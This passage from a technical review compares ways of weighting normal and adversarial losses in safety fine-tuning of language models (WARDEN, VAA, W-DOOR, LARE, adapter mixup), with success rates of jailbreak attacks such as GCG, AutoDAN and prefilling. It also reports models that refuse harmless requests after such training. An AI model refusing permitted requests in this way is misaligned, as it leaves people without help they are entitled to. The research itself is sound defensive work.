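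A limit on the loss is easier to interpret than a weight. A weight of 0.68 doesn't indicate how the model will behave, whereas a limit of 0.105 on the loss per token of a refusal corresponds to an average probability of about 0.9 for each token, even under attack. Hounie and colleagues state their limits directly as probabilities. People can discuss such a target before training, and it plausibly carries over from one model to another better than a weight does, though none of these experiments tests that.

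The target limits the loss on the attack used in training, so a weaker attack search makes the same target easier to meet. Even when that loss is low, a new attack can still have a high success rate.

The method also needs a starting multiplier and a learning rate for it. Like ProEAT's rule, it is sensitive to the scale of the loss. If a refusal's loss is summed over its tokens instead of averaged, and the limit is scaled to match, the final balance in this method stays the same. But the weighted gradient then changes far more with each violation, so ρ must be smaller.

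### Oscillation and limits that cannot be met

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it lags behind the model. By the time the model meets the limit, the multiplier is usually too high, and the model overshoots. The resulting oscillations die out in the toy run, but with ρ = 3 and everything else unchanged, they never do. A moving average of the loss smooths out noise between batches but adds more lag. Oscillation matters because the developer keeps the model from one moment of training, so whether that model is robust or helpful could depend on when the run stopped.

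There is a deeper cause that a smaller ρ does not cure. Fixed weights can miss compromises where the trade-off curve bulges, and so can a constant multiplier. If the limit lies in such a bulge, the multiplier keeps swinging between values that send the model to the helpful end of the curve and values that send it to the robust end. Hounie and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term for the violation. The weight on the constraint then becomes

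$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda + 2\kappa\,(L_a - c)\big),$$

where κ sets the strength of the extra term. With λ = 0.7, κ = 0.5 and a violation of 0.4, the weight is 1.1 at once, before λ itself has changed. The term pushes back as soon as the model leaves the limit, which can hold it in place. κ must be large enough, and no one knows in advance how large, although Hounie and colleagues found that results depended little on it.

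A limit that no model can meet causes worse trouble. Suppose the adversarial loss cannot fall below 0.3 and the developer sets the limit at 0.2. The multiplier then grows by at least 0.1ρ at every step. With ρ = 0.1, it reaches 10 within 1,000 steps, and the normal loss then has less than a tenth of the total weight. A chat model trained this way could end up refusing every request. With per-example limits, the same can happen to the multiplier for a single example. If a word substitution has made a review's label wrong, the multiplier for that review keeps rising while the model correctly predicts a different label.

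Capping the multiplier keeps it from growing without bound, but training at the cap is fixed-weight mixing again. Hounie and colleagues loosen each limit by an amount u and add a penalty of βu². Minimising βu² − λu gives u = λ/(2β), so the multiplier settles at 2βu. If β is 5 and the limit is out of reach by 0.1, the multiplier stops near 1. A larger β enforces the limit more strictly, and an infinite one restores the original problem. They present β as a tunable parameter that controls the trade-off between the objective and the constraint, as the loss weight did.

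## What does extra weight on the hardest adversarial examples add?

The limits that Hounie and colleagues set give every training example its own weight. The adversarial loss can also have uneven weights without any limits, while the loss weights w_n and w_a stay constant:

$$L = w_n L_n + w_a \sum_{i=1}^{B} q_i L_i, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

L_i is the adversarial loss on example i in a batch of B examples, and q_i is that example's share of the total weight. Plain averaging sets every q_i to 1/B.

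MixAT, a method for chat models, fixes these shares by the kind of example. It applies CAT's embedding-space attack to reworded harmful requests half of the time and to the plain requests otherwise. *MixAT* (2025) varied the reworded share in tests on Zephyr-7B. A low share made the model less resistant to persuasive rewordings, while a high share could make it easier to attack with plain harmful requests. Utility hardly changed. An uneven mix within the adversarial loss can therefore leave the model undertrained against one kind of attack, whatever the weight on the loss as a whole.

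### A worst-case average

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, let the shares depend on the current losses. Their method, WARDEN, trains on the worst weighted average that an opponent could form by moving weight between examples, within a budget ε:

$$\max_q \Big\{\sum_i q_i L_i - \kappa D(q)\Big\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(q) = \sum_i q_i \log(B q_i) \le \epsilon$$

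D is the KL divergence between the shares and equal weights. It is zero when all shares are equal and log B when one example has all the weight. The small constant κ keeps the calculation stable.

The paper describes this as training on the worst distribution near the training data. It measures nearness by KL divergence, which becomes infinite if a distribution puts any weight on a prompt outside the data. Every nearby distribution is therefore a reweighting of existing examples, so WARDEN can't close the gap in coverage that Hu and colleagues describe.

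A multiplier λ enforces the budget, as in constrained training. For a given λ, the opponent's best shares are

$$q_i = \frac{e^{L_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/T}}, \qquad T = \lambda + \kappa,$$

and substituting them back gives the log-sum-exp objective that the model minimises:

$$\lambda\epsilon + T \log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_i e^{L_i/T}\Big)$$

T works like a temperature. Take four examples with adversarial losses of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and let κ be 0.1:

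| λ | Share at loss 0.5 | Share at loss 1 | Share at loss 2 | Share at loss 4 | Value of the T log(…) term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| 9.9 (T = 10) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.97 |
| 0.9 (T = 1) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 2.81 |

At a large λ, the method is close to plain averaging. At a small λ, the hardest example gets over four-fifths of the weight. As T approaches zero, the last column approaches the largest loss, 4. For large T, the term is roughly the average loss plus 1/(2T) times the variance of the losses, so the method penalises uneven losses across examples.

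Exponentials are always positive, so negative losses such as CAT's cause no trouble here, unlike in ProEAT's loss-proportional rule.

### Effect on the balance with the normal loss

The shares always add up to 1, so the nominal weight of the adversarial loss doesn't change, but its effective weight can. Suppose each of the four losses is the cross-entropy on a single refusal token. The model then gives that token probabilities of 0.61, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02, and the gradient sizes are 0.39, 0.63, 0.86 and 0.98. If all four gradients point the same way, the plain average has length 0.72 and the weighted average at λ = 0.9 has length 0.94, which is the same as raising w_a from 1 to 1.31.

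If the four gradients are at right angles, their average has length 0.38, while the gradient concentrated on one example has length 0.81, about 2.2 times as long, because averaging unrelated gradients shortens the result. The earlier work on over-refusal found that the gradients of harmful requests resemble one another, which suggests a factor nearer to 1.3.

CAT's away term has the opposite effect. Its gradient is smaller on hard examples, where the harmful reply is still likely, so the net shift depends on the base method. WARDEN does not correct for this shift. A lower ASR after reweighting could therefore come from a better choice of examples or from a stronger push toward refusal.

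### Three ways to set λ

Zhang and colleagues compare three treatments of λ:

- **Fixed.** λ is a constant that the developer chooses.
- **Learned.** λ starts at 5 and moves by a small gradient step at each training step.
- **Solved.** At each step, a bisection search finds the λ that minimises the objective for the current batch.

The derivative of the objective with respect to λ is ε − D(q), so the solved λ makes D(q) equal to ε, or is zero if D(q) is within the budget ε at λ = 0. For the four losses with ε = 0.1, λ is about 3.07 and the shares are 0.15, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.44.

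The effect of a fixed λ depends on the spread of the losses, while a solved λ adjusts when the losses change scale. If training cuts all four losses to a tenth, the solved λ falls to about 0.22 and the shares stay the same. A λ fixed at 3.07 would then give nearly equal shares, from 0.24 to 0.27. If the losses were ten times larger, that fixed λ would give 99.8% of the weight to the hardest example.

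A falling λ does not show that the weighting is getting sharper. Zhang and colleagues report that the solved λ dropped quickly during training and interpret this as a move towards worst-case training. But the solved version never moves more weight than ε allows, and its λ also falls when the losses get closer together, as they would in successful training.

Each example's share of the weight is relative to the other examples in its batch. A batch of hard examples gets no more total weight than a batch of easy ones, so the worst case is milder than it would be over the whole training set.

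### Results on four models

WARDEN replaces only the averaging step in an existing method. Zhang and colleagues added it to CAT, MixAT and CAPO, the variant of CAT without a normal loss. They kept each method's attacks, utility weight and training budget, and chose ε and κ separately for each run.

They trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The robustness tests used 40 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection in four forms: plain, inside human-written jailbreaks, and under the AutoDAN and GCG attacks. The table gives the average ASR over the four forms and the share of the 40 harmless requests from the CAT experiments that the model answered.

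| Model | Base method | ASR, base | ASR, learned λ | ASR, solved λ | Harmless answered, base | Harmless answered, learned λ | Harmless answered, solved λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | Not reported | 97.5% | 100% | Not reported |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
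| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | Not reported | 90% | 100% | Not reported |

WARDEN lowered the average ASR in 14 of 16 comparisons, and in the other two the base method had already reached zero. The clearest gain came from adding it to CAPO on Mistral with a solved λ, where average ASR fell from 44.12% to 20.63%. ASR fell under every form of attack, from 67.5% to 32.5% on plain requests, from 29% to 7.5% on human jailbreaks, from 25% to 15% under AutoDAN and from 55% to 27.5% under GCG. Average utility barely changed, from 73.79% to 74.05%. Plain CAT still did better on the same model, with an ASR of 10% and a utility of 75.76%, so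 the choice of base method mattered more than the reweighting.

On Zephyr, the solved version of CAPO cut ASR from 22.62% to 12.13%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Knowledge and reasoning scores each fell by less than three points, so they would not have shown this drop. The drop may be because CAPO has no normal loss to counter stronger training towards refusal, only a comparison with the original model on harmful requests. CAT has a normal loss, and it still answered at least 95% of harmless requests in seven of eight WARDEN runs. The exception was the learned version on Llama-3, which fell to 65%.

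The gains on CAT are small compared with the differences between training runs. Zhang and colleagues tested a released CAT model and one they trained themselves. On Llama-3, the released model had an ASR of 1.25% and answered 85% of harmless requests, while the retrained one had an ASR of 6.25% and answered 100%. The solved version's ASR was 4.5%, between the two. The MixAT rows compare WARDEN only with released models, so those comparisons also include differences between training runs.

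The tests also leave out the kind of attack that CAT handles worst. In *MixAT*, a retrained CAT version of Llama-3 had ASRs of 0%, 5%, 0% and 7.5% on the four forms that Zhang and colleagues used, an average of about 3%, but the rewriting attack PAIR succeeded 70% of the time on the same model.

The harmless requests were also easy. MixAT's version of Llama-3 answered 85% of them but only 40% of the XSTest questions, of which the original model answered 98%. A model with a high harmless score in the WARDEN results may therefore still refuse many other harmless questions.

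### What the λ ablation shows

Zhang and colleagues compared the treatments of λ using CAPO on Mistral:

| Treatment | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| CAPO without reweighting | 44.1% |
| Fixed λ = 5 | 53.6% |
| Learned λ, starting at 5 | 36.9% |
| Solved λ | 20.6% |

A fixed λ was worse than no reweighting at all. The form of CAPO's loss suggests a reason. Xhonneux and colleagues define it as a squared distance,

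$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where h is how much more the attacked model prefers the refusal than the original model did, in log-probability, and 1/(2β) is the target margin. (Both papers print a minus sign before the square, which must be a slip, since minimising it would drive h away from the margin.) With a margin of 2, examples with h of 0 and −10 have losses of 4 and 144. At λ = 5, the harder example gets practically all the weight. Once training has brought h to 1 and 2, the losses are 1 and 0, and the weights are almost equal. A fixed λ could therefore be too sharp early in training and almost inactive later.

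This explanation does not account for the learned version, which should have behaved almost the same as the fixed one. The derivative ε − D(q) can't exceed ε, which was 0.1 in the corresponding main run, and the learning rate for λ was 0.001. Over CAPO's roughly 360 training steps, λ could fall by at most 0.04 under plain gradient steps, or by about 0.4 under Adam, so it would still have been above 4.6 at the end. The fixed and learned runs therefore trained on nearly the same objective, but their results differ by 17 points.

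Either the runs differed in another setting, such as κ, or chance variation between runs is about as large as the solved version's lead over the learned one. Chance is plausible because randomness affected models with an intermediate ASR most in the *MixAT* experiments, and the test used only 40 harmful requests.

The CAT runs don't support the ranking either. They used learning rates of 0.0001 or lower for λ, so λ would stay within a few tenths of 5 over CAT's 780 steps. λ was therefore effectively fixed in these "learned" runs, and they had a lower ASR than the solved version on three of the four models. However, one of those differences was only 0.1 points, and another, on Llama-3, came with heavy over-refusal.

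The ablation gives some support to adaptive control. On CAPO, setting λ from each batch worked much better than holding it at 5, and the solved version also did better than the learned one on Zephyr. But the ablation doesn't show that λ has to change during training. The paper doesn't describe the natural control, which is a new run with a constant λ taken from the values the solver settled on, like the GradNorm rerun with averaged weights.

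The budget ε needs tuning too. In a sweep with the solved version of CAPO on Mistral, ASR was lowest at an ε of about 0.1 and rose at larger values. The best values of ε for the main runs ranged from 0.05 to 0.8.

None of these experiments tests the weight between the normal and adversarial losses. The ablation uses CAPO, which has no normal loss and therefore no such weight. In the CAT and MixAT runs, WARDEN kept the base method's utility weight, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary it. A larger constant w_a in plain CAT might have lowered ASR by as much.

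### Weights for groups of examples

A rule can also weight whole groups of examples. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (VAA; Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses groups to protect a chat model against a different threat. Users of a fine-tuning service may upload data containing harmful examples, and training on that data can undo the model's refusals. The developer applies VAA earlier, while training the model to refuse.

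VAA first finds the refusals that later fine-tuning is most likely to undo. The researchers fine-tune an already safe model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data, and repeatedly check its replies to the safety training prompts. If the model replied safely to a prompt at the start but harmfully at any later check, the prompt goes into the "vulnerable" group. All others go into the much larger "invulnerable" group.

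Training then repeats these steps:

1. A sampler draws one of the two groups according to its current probabilities, which start equal, and takes a batch from it.
2. The method finds a small change to the model's parameters that raises the batch's loss. This change imitates later fine-tuning.
3. The model trains on (1 − λ) times its ordinary loss plus λ times its loss after the change. Here λ is a preset schedule that rises from 0 to 1.
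4. The sampler divides the batch's loss by the group's probability to get a reward r, multiplies the probability by e^(ηr), and rescales both probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose η is 0.1 and both groups have a probability of 0.5. A vulnerable batch with a loss of 1.2 has a reward of 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4, which raises its group's probability to 0.56. An invulnerable batch with a loss of 0.3 would raise its group's probability only to 0.515. Over many draws, the probability of the group with the higher loss rises. Dividing the loss by the probability makes up for drawing a group less often.

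Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks, with 10% harmful data in each. On average, 34.5% of the model's replies to harmful instructions were harmful after ordinary safety training and 24.8% after VAA. Accuracy on the tasks stayed about the same (56.2% and 56.8%). The groups found with Llama-2 also reduced harmful replies on Qwen2.5-7B, from 33.1% to 22.1%. VAA takes about 1.5 times as many backward passes as ordinary safety training.

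The tests of the sampler used one task, the classification of film reviews:

| Safety training | Harmful replies | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.87% | 91.00% |
| VAA without groups | 26.42% | 90.08% |
| Invulnerable group only | 33.98% | 91.20% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26% | 90.15% |
| Constant shares, from inverse group frequency | 28.64% | 90.35% |
| VAA | 20.00% | 91.00% |

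Grouping the examples accounts for about half of VAA's gain over ordinary training, and the parameter changes plausibly account for the rest. Training only on the vulnerable group did worse than training without groups, so the easy examples still matter. The adaptive sampler beat all three constant mixtures, but two of those were extremes, and the table doesn't cover a range of shares in between. VAA has no loss on ordinary instructions at this stage, so it balances two kinds of safety example rather than safety against usefulness.

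### Weights for tokens

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, weight individual tokens. Their base method, DOOR, trains the model to refuse even after the first few words of a harmful reply, and separately lowers the probability of harmful replies. The weighted version, W-DOOR, multiplies the loss on each refusal token by

$$\beta_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

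where π* is the probability of the token under a model with safety training, π_ref is its probability under a reference model, and τ is 5 in the main results. If the safer model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the ratio is 16 and the weight is 1.74. A token that both models find equally likely has a weight of 1. The extra weight goes to the words that turn a reply into a refusal.

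These weights measure how much a token matters for safety, not how hard it is for the current model. Neither π* nor π_ref is the model being trained, so the weights don't adapt to its progress. They also don't have to average 1. The total loss multiplies the safety losses by a constant 0.2 and the loss on ordinary instructions by 0.8. If the token weights average 1.3, the refusal loss counts as if its weight were 0.26, which shifts its balance with the loss on ordinary instructions.

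| Model | Training | ASR, prefilling | ASR, multi-turn | ASR, GCG | XSTest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 54.7% | 52.1% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 9.3% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 9.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 34.6% | 55.4% | 19.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DOOR | 0.9% | 52.5% | 10.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | W-DOOR | 0.5% | 34.7% | 10.3% | 44.0% |

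DOOR supplies most of the protection against prefilling attacks, which supply the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue. The token weights add little there and almost nothing against GCG. Their largest gain is on Gemma, against multi-turn attacks that lead up to the harmful request over several messages. Both models also refused 3.3 percentage points more of the XSTest questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the randomly cut reply openings in the training data are harmless, which teaches the model to switch to a refusal after harmless text.

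### Noisy and mislabelled examples

A high loss can mean that an example is hard or that its label is wrong. Suppose the safety data include a harmless request by mistake. A good model keeps answering it, so the adversarial loss on that request stays high while the others fall. If the four losses in the WARDEN example become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4, a fixed λ of 0.9 gives the mislabelled request 94% of the weight. Training then pushes the model hardest to refuse a request it should answer.

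The budget ε limits the harm by capping the weight any one example can take. In a batch of eight, that cap is about 29% when ε is 0.1, 54% when it is 0.5 and 67% when it is 0.8, compared with 12.5% under plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results at large ε to overemphasis on a few high-loss examples. They did not check whether those examples were mislabelled, so they may have been sound but too few to learn from. Requests on the border between harmful and harmless probably also produce high losses, and extra weight on them could contribute to over-refusal like Zephyr's.

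Unlike a rule based only on training loss, WETAR's rule can in principle separate useful hard examples from bad ones, because it gives zero weight to any text whose gradient would raise the loss on held-out examples.

Weighting by group is less sensitive to noise because examples don't have individual weights. When Chen and colleagues swapped 10% of the examples between VAA's two groups, harmful replies rose only from 20.00% to 21.08%. Token weights can also be noisy. Zhao and colleagues found that some of W-DOOR's large weights went to unimportant tokens, possibly because the reference model had never seen the training data.

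## Does dynamic weighting beat the best fixed weight, and how can one tell?

A dynamic rule can look good because it is compared with a weak baseline, such as the single constant weight in the ablations of E²AT and WARDEN. A fairer baseline is the best constant weight that a developer could find with the same effort. There are theoretical limits on how far a dynamic rule can beat that baseline, and in large multi-task experiments the advantage mostly disappeared.

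### Where training settles

ProEAT's rule, if it settles, ends at a stationary point of a fixed mixture, and the same holds for other dynamic rules. If plain gradient descent stops at parameters θ* with positive weights w_n* and w_a*, its update there is zero:

$$w_n^*\,g_n(\theta^*) + w_a^*\,g_a(\theta^*) = 0.$$

A run with the weights fixed at w_n* and w_a* also has a zero update at θ*. This is true however the rule sets its weights, whether from loss size, learning speed, gradient angles or a multiplier. It is also true for CAT, whose attack search does not maximise the training loss, because the argument requires only that the update is zero at θ*.

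The result also holds for methods that never compute a weight. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) uses Pareto-stationary points, where no small step lowers every loss at once. With two losses whose gradients are not zero, the gradients at such a point have exactly opposite directions. If their lengths are 1 and 5, the gradients cancel when weighted by 5/6 and 1/6. Any method that stops only when it can no longer improve both losses therefore stops at a stationary point of some fixed mixture.

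A zero gradient at θ* does not guarantee that a run with fixed weights would reach θ*, or stay there if it did, so a dynamic rule could still beat the best fixed weight.

### Compromises that fixed weights cannot hold

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives two guarantees for fixed weights. First, the model that minimises a sum of the losses with fixed positive weights always lies on the trade-off curve, because any model that did better on one loss and no worse on the other would have a lower sum. Second, if both losses are convex (bowl-shaped), every point on the curve can be reached with some choice of fixed weights. In that case, no algorithm can beat well-chosen fixed weights if training runs to convergence.

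Neural network losses are not convex, so the second guarantee can fail. Suppose the best attainable models have a normal loss of t and an adversarial loss of 1 − 0.8t − 0.2t², for t between 0 and 1. This curve bulges slightly away from the point where both losses are zero.

| Model | Normal loss | Adversarial loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
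| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Most robust | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A fixed-weight sum of the two losses is always lowest at one end of this curve, and the weights only determine which end. ProEAT's rule descends the sum of the squared losses, so it settles near the middle, at losses of 0.53 and 0.52 with almost equal weights. Holding those weights constant also gives a zero gradient at that point, but the weighted sum is at a maximum along the curve there, so a little noise sends the fixed-weight run towards one end. The dynamic rule is stable there because it gives more weight to whichever loss starts to rise.

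It is less clear whether real trade-off curves have such bulges. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear network in which k regression tasks share one hidden layer. If that layer has at least k units, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model allows, so the trade-off curve shrinks to a single point that any weights reach. With fewer units, the tasks must share limited capacity. The attainable results form several surfaces that cross one another, and a balanced compromise can sit in a valley where they meet, which no fixed weights reach. On a real dataset, specialised methods found balanced solutions that fixed-weight sums missed.

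The three-task example doesn't carry over to two tasks. With two tasks and one hidden unit, the attainable results lie on an ellipse, which has no inward bends, so fixed weights can reach every point on the trade-off curve. This is mildly reassuring about using fixed weights for one normal and one adversarial loss. It is less reassuring when each kind of attack adds its own loss, and language models are far from linear in any case.

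The same paper proposes randomisation as a remedy. In the example above, a system that picks one of the two end models at random for each request has average losses of 0.5 and 0.5, which are better than the balanced model's. This improves the averages, but an attacker who fails against the robust model can retry until the request goes to the other model. A compromise that only a dynamic rule can hold may therefore be more useful in adversarial training than in multi-task learning.

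### Runs that stop early

Fine-tuning often ends before the model settles, and then the route matters too. The two-parameter toy model happens to be a case where some constant always does as well. Start at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.5 and take two steps:

| Normal and adversarial weights | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8, then 0.8 and 0.2 | (−0.6, 0.9) | (0.3, 1.05) |
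| Constant 0.6 and 0.4 | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.3, 1.05) |
| Constant 0.5 and 0.5 | (0, 0.75) | (0, 1.125) |

Each step covers half of the remaining distance, so it also erases half of the previous step's effect. The second step therefore counts twice as much as the first, and the schedule ends at the same point as a constant normal weight of ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.6, not the schedule's plain average of 0.5. Every schedule whose normal and adversarial weights add up to 1 at each step has an equivalent constant here, because both losses curve equally in all directions.

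In real networks, the order of training data can matter a lot. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 26.25 billion tokens of general text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. The model scored 36.62% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, when the mathematics came last, 0.76% when it came first, and 27.67% when it was trained on both together. The two ordered schedules put all the weight on one kind of text at a time, whereas dynamic rules usually vary the weights far less.

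### What the multi-task comparisons found

Papers that introduce a dynamic method usually report that it beats a fixed sum. In 2022, two groups reran such comparisons with better baselines.

Kurin and colleagues tested the simplest baseline, which gives every loss a weight of 1, and added standard measures against overfitting such as early stopping and dropout. No specialised method consistently beat it in image tasks or in reinforcement learning. When they trained each method ten times on a task with two overlapping handwritten digits, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. They suspect that many specialised methods help partly by reducing overfitting. They also note that several earlier papers report results on validation data, which makes it easier to overfit.

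Xin and colleagues tuned the fixed weights as well. In their main experiment, they trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese, keeping the networks small so that the two languages would compete for capacity. For the baseline, they varied the French share of the data from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates at each share, training 54 models in all. They compared these with five other methods, including GradNorm, a method that removes conflicting parts of the gradients, and one that draws the weights at random. All five fell on the same trade-off curve between the two languages as the fixed mixtures. In most of the runs whose weights they plotted, the weights barely changed.

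The dynamic methods did worse when one task had little data. Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had 610,320 training examples against about 41 million for French. A fixed mixture with shares of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results, while the dynamic methods stayed near equal weights and generalised significantly worse. Adversarial fine-tuning resembles this case because its sets of harmful requests are also small.

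Dynamic methods also slow training. Computing a separate gradient for each language cut the speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network with four times as many layers, trained with fixed weights, ran at about 5 steps per second and had a better trade-off curve throughout.

The two groups disagree about equal weights. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models on a street-scene benchmark used a weight below 0.2 for object labelling, whose loss is about ten times the depth loss. Equal weights are therefore a risky substitute for the best fixed weight, particularly when the losses differ in scale.

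Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) questions whether the earlier critiques tested specialised methods on representative problems. In its own experiments, it held constant the weights that a dynamic method had produced, much like the GradNorm rerun with averaged weights. The fixed runs performed comparably but could be much less stable. Such instability would be expected at the top of a hill on the trade-off curve, though an unsuitable learning rate could also cause it. *AutoScale* (2025) starts from the finding that sums with tuned fixed weights match or beat specialised methods in practice, and tries to find those weights within one training run.

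None of these experiments included an adversarial loss. Attack searches make each training run need more compute, so avoiding a sweep over fixed weights is more useful in adversarial training than in translation.

### One adaptive run against a full grid

Li and colleagues provide the kind of comparison that adversarial fine-tuning lacks. Their rule, LARE, keeps a running average of the loss on each kind of text and sets

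$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{L_i}},$$

scaled so that the average weight over the tokens that count towards the loss stays at 1. A smaller loss gets a larger weight, the reverse of ProEAT's rule. If general text has a loss of 2.5 and mathematics 0.5, mathematics gets √5 ≈ 2.24 times the weight. The reasoning is that random noise in a gradient grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so dividing by that root evens out the noise. Li and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier and present it only as motivation for language models.

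Every run trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 30 billion tokens, seven parts general text to one part mathematics. The data order, optimizer (Muon) and learning rates were also the same. All loss weights stayed at 1 for the first 20,000 of 57,220 steps.

| Weight on general text : mathematics | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 31.40% | 27.67% |
| 1:2 | 32.27% | 38.59% |
| 1:3 | 32.08% | 42.46% |
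| 1:4 | 32.07% | 43.29% |
| 1:7 | 31.19% | 48.98% |
| LARE | 32.24% | 39.80% |

LARE beat equal weights by 0.84 points on MMLU and 12.13 on GSM8K. With 1,319 GSM8K questions, the GSM8K gain is more than six standard errors if the choice of questions is the only source of error. The MMLU gain is 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own. Against a fixed 1:2 weighting, LARE was 0.03 points lower on MMLU and 1.21 points higher on GSM8K, and neither difference exceeds its standard error.

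LARE's ratio averaged 2.30 from step 25,000 onwards. Linear interpolation between the results for fixed ratios of 1:2 and 1:3 predicts scores of 32.21% and 39.75% at a constant 2.30, and LARE scored 32.24% and 39.80%. The match is this close partly by luck, but it still suggests that the rule found a reasonable ratio and gained little from varying it. Li and colleagues did not train a model at a constant 2.30 or replay LARE's weights in a second run, and each score comes from a single run.

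With two other optimizers, the best fixed weights, 1:4, beat LARE on both MMLU and GSM8K. Under AdamW, 1:4 scored 31.83% on MMLU and 39.20% on GSM8K, while LARE scored 31.40% and 33.66%. Under ActGD, an optimizer from the same paper, 1:4 scored 32.20% and 40.18%, while LARE scored 31.99% and 34.50%. With Muon, 1:4 scored 0.17 points lower than LARE on MMLU but 3.49 points higher on GSM8K. A developer who had found 1:4 with one optimizer could have reused it with the others.

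Li and colleagues claim only that LARE reaches a competitive region without the four extra training runs of a sweep. This saves a meaningful amount of compute in pretraining, but less in fine-tuning, where runs are much shorter.

In their experiments, doubling the weight on mathematics improved both scores, whether the data ratio was held at 7:1 or at 3:1. A baseline sweep that varies only the shares of the data can therefore miss good fixed settings.

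### A trade-off curve from two training runs

Adapters offer another cheap rival. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *ADAPTERS MIXUP*, train one adapter on ordinary examples and another on adversarial examples, then add a blend of the two to the frozen model:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \beta\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}$$

θ₀ holds the pre-trained parameters and each Δ the changes that an adapter makes. Changing β requires no further training. In the two-parameter toy model, the blends trace exactly the trade-off curve that a sweep of fixed loss weights would trace. A real network offers no such guarantee.

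The results below are for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, averaged over five classification tasks and four word-substitution attacks that the defender knew in advance:

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapter only | 91.7% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial adapter only | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| One model trained on both kinds of data | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Two fully fine-tuned models, averaged | 77.1% | 59.8% |
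| Two adapters, averaged (β = 0.5) | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| Two adapters, β chosen for each input | 91.6% | 71.4% |

The plain average of the two adapters beat joint training on both measures, and also did so on BERT. Averaging two fully fine-tuned models did much worse, which fits Nguyen and Le's explanation that the method needs models that lie close together. The method in the last row sets β according to how uncertain each adapter's predictions are, since a model trained only on ordinary text tends to be unsure about attacked text.

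Nguyen and Le also scanned β in steps of 0.1 for test sets with different proportions of attacked text. On each test set, the best β did much better than a constant 0.5. The scan gives 11 compromises from two training runs, while a sweep of loss weights would need 11 runs.

The averages get worse as more adapters are added. With adapters for three known attacks, the plain average's ordinary accuracy fell to 76.4%, compared with 86.1% for joint training. The tests on unfamiliar attacks also seem to use stored sets of attacked texts. A fresh attack on the combined model could be designed to keep the model's predictions confident, so that the input looks ordinary and β stays high.

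Nguyen and Le tested only classifiers and left text generation to future work. In a chat model, an adapter trained only on harmful requests might refuse everything, and a blend that includes it might also refuse harmless requests. But the test takes two runs, so a paper on dynamic weighting could easily include it.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

The steps below apply to a chat model trained on a normal and an adversarial loss. The first five cover training and the last four cover testing.

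1. Give both sides the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of runs, learning rates and attack steps. Otherwise the new rule may win because it had more attempts. Xin and colleagues simulated searches that try only three learning rates, a factor of ten apart. Shifting the three values moved the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did.
2. Train a grid of fixed weights, for example seven adversarial shares from 0.05 to 0.95 with three learning rates each, which makes 21 runs. If the best weight lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid. This guards against a badly chosen constant.
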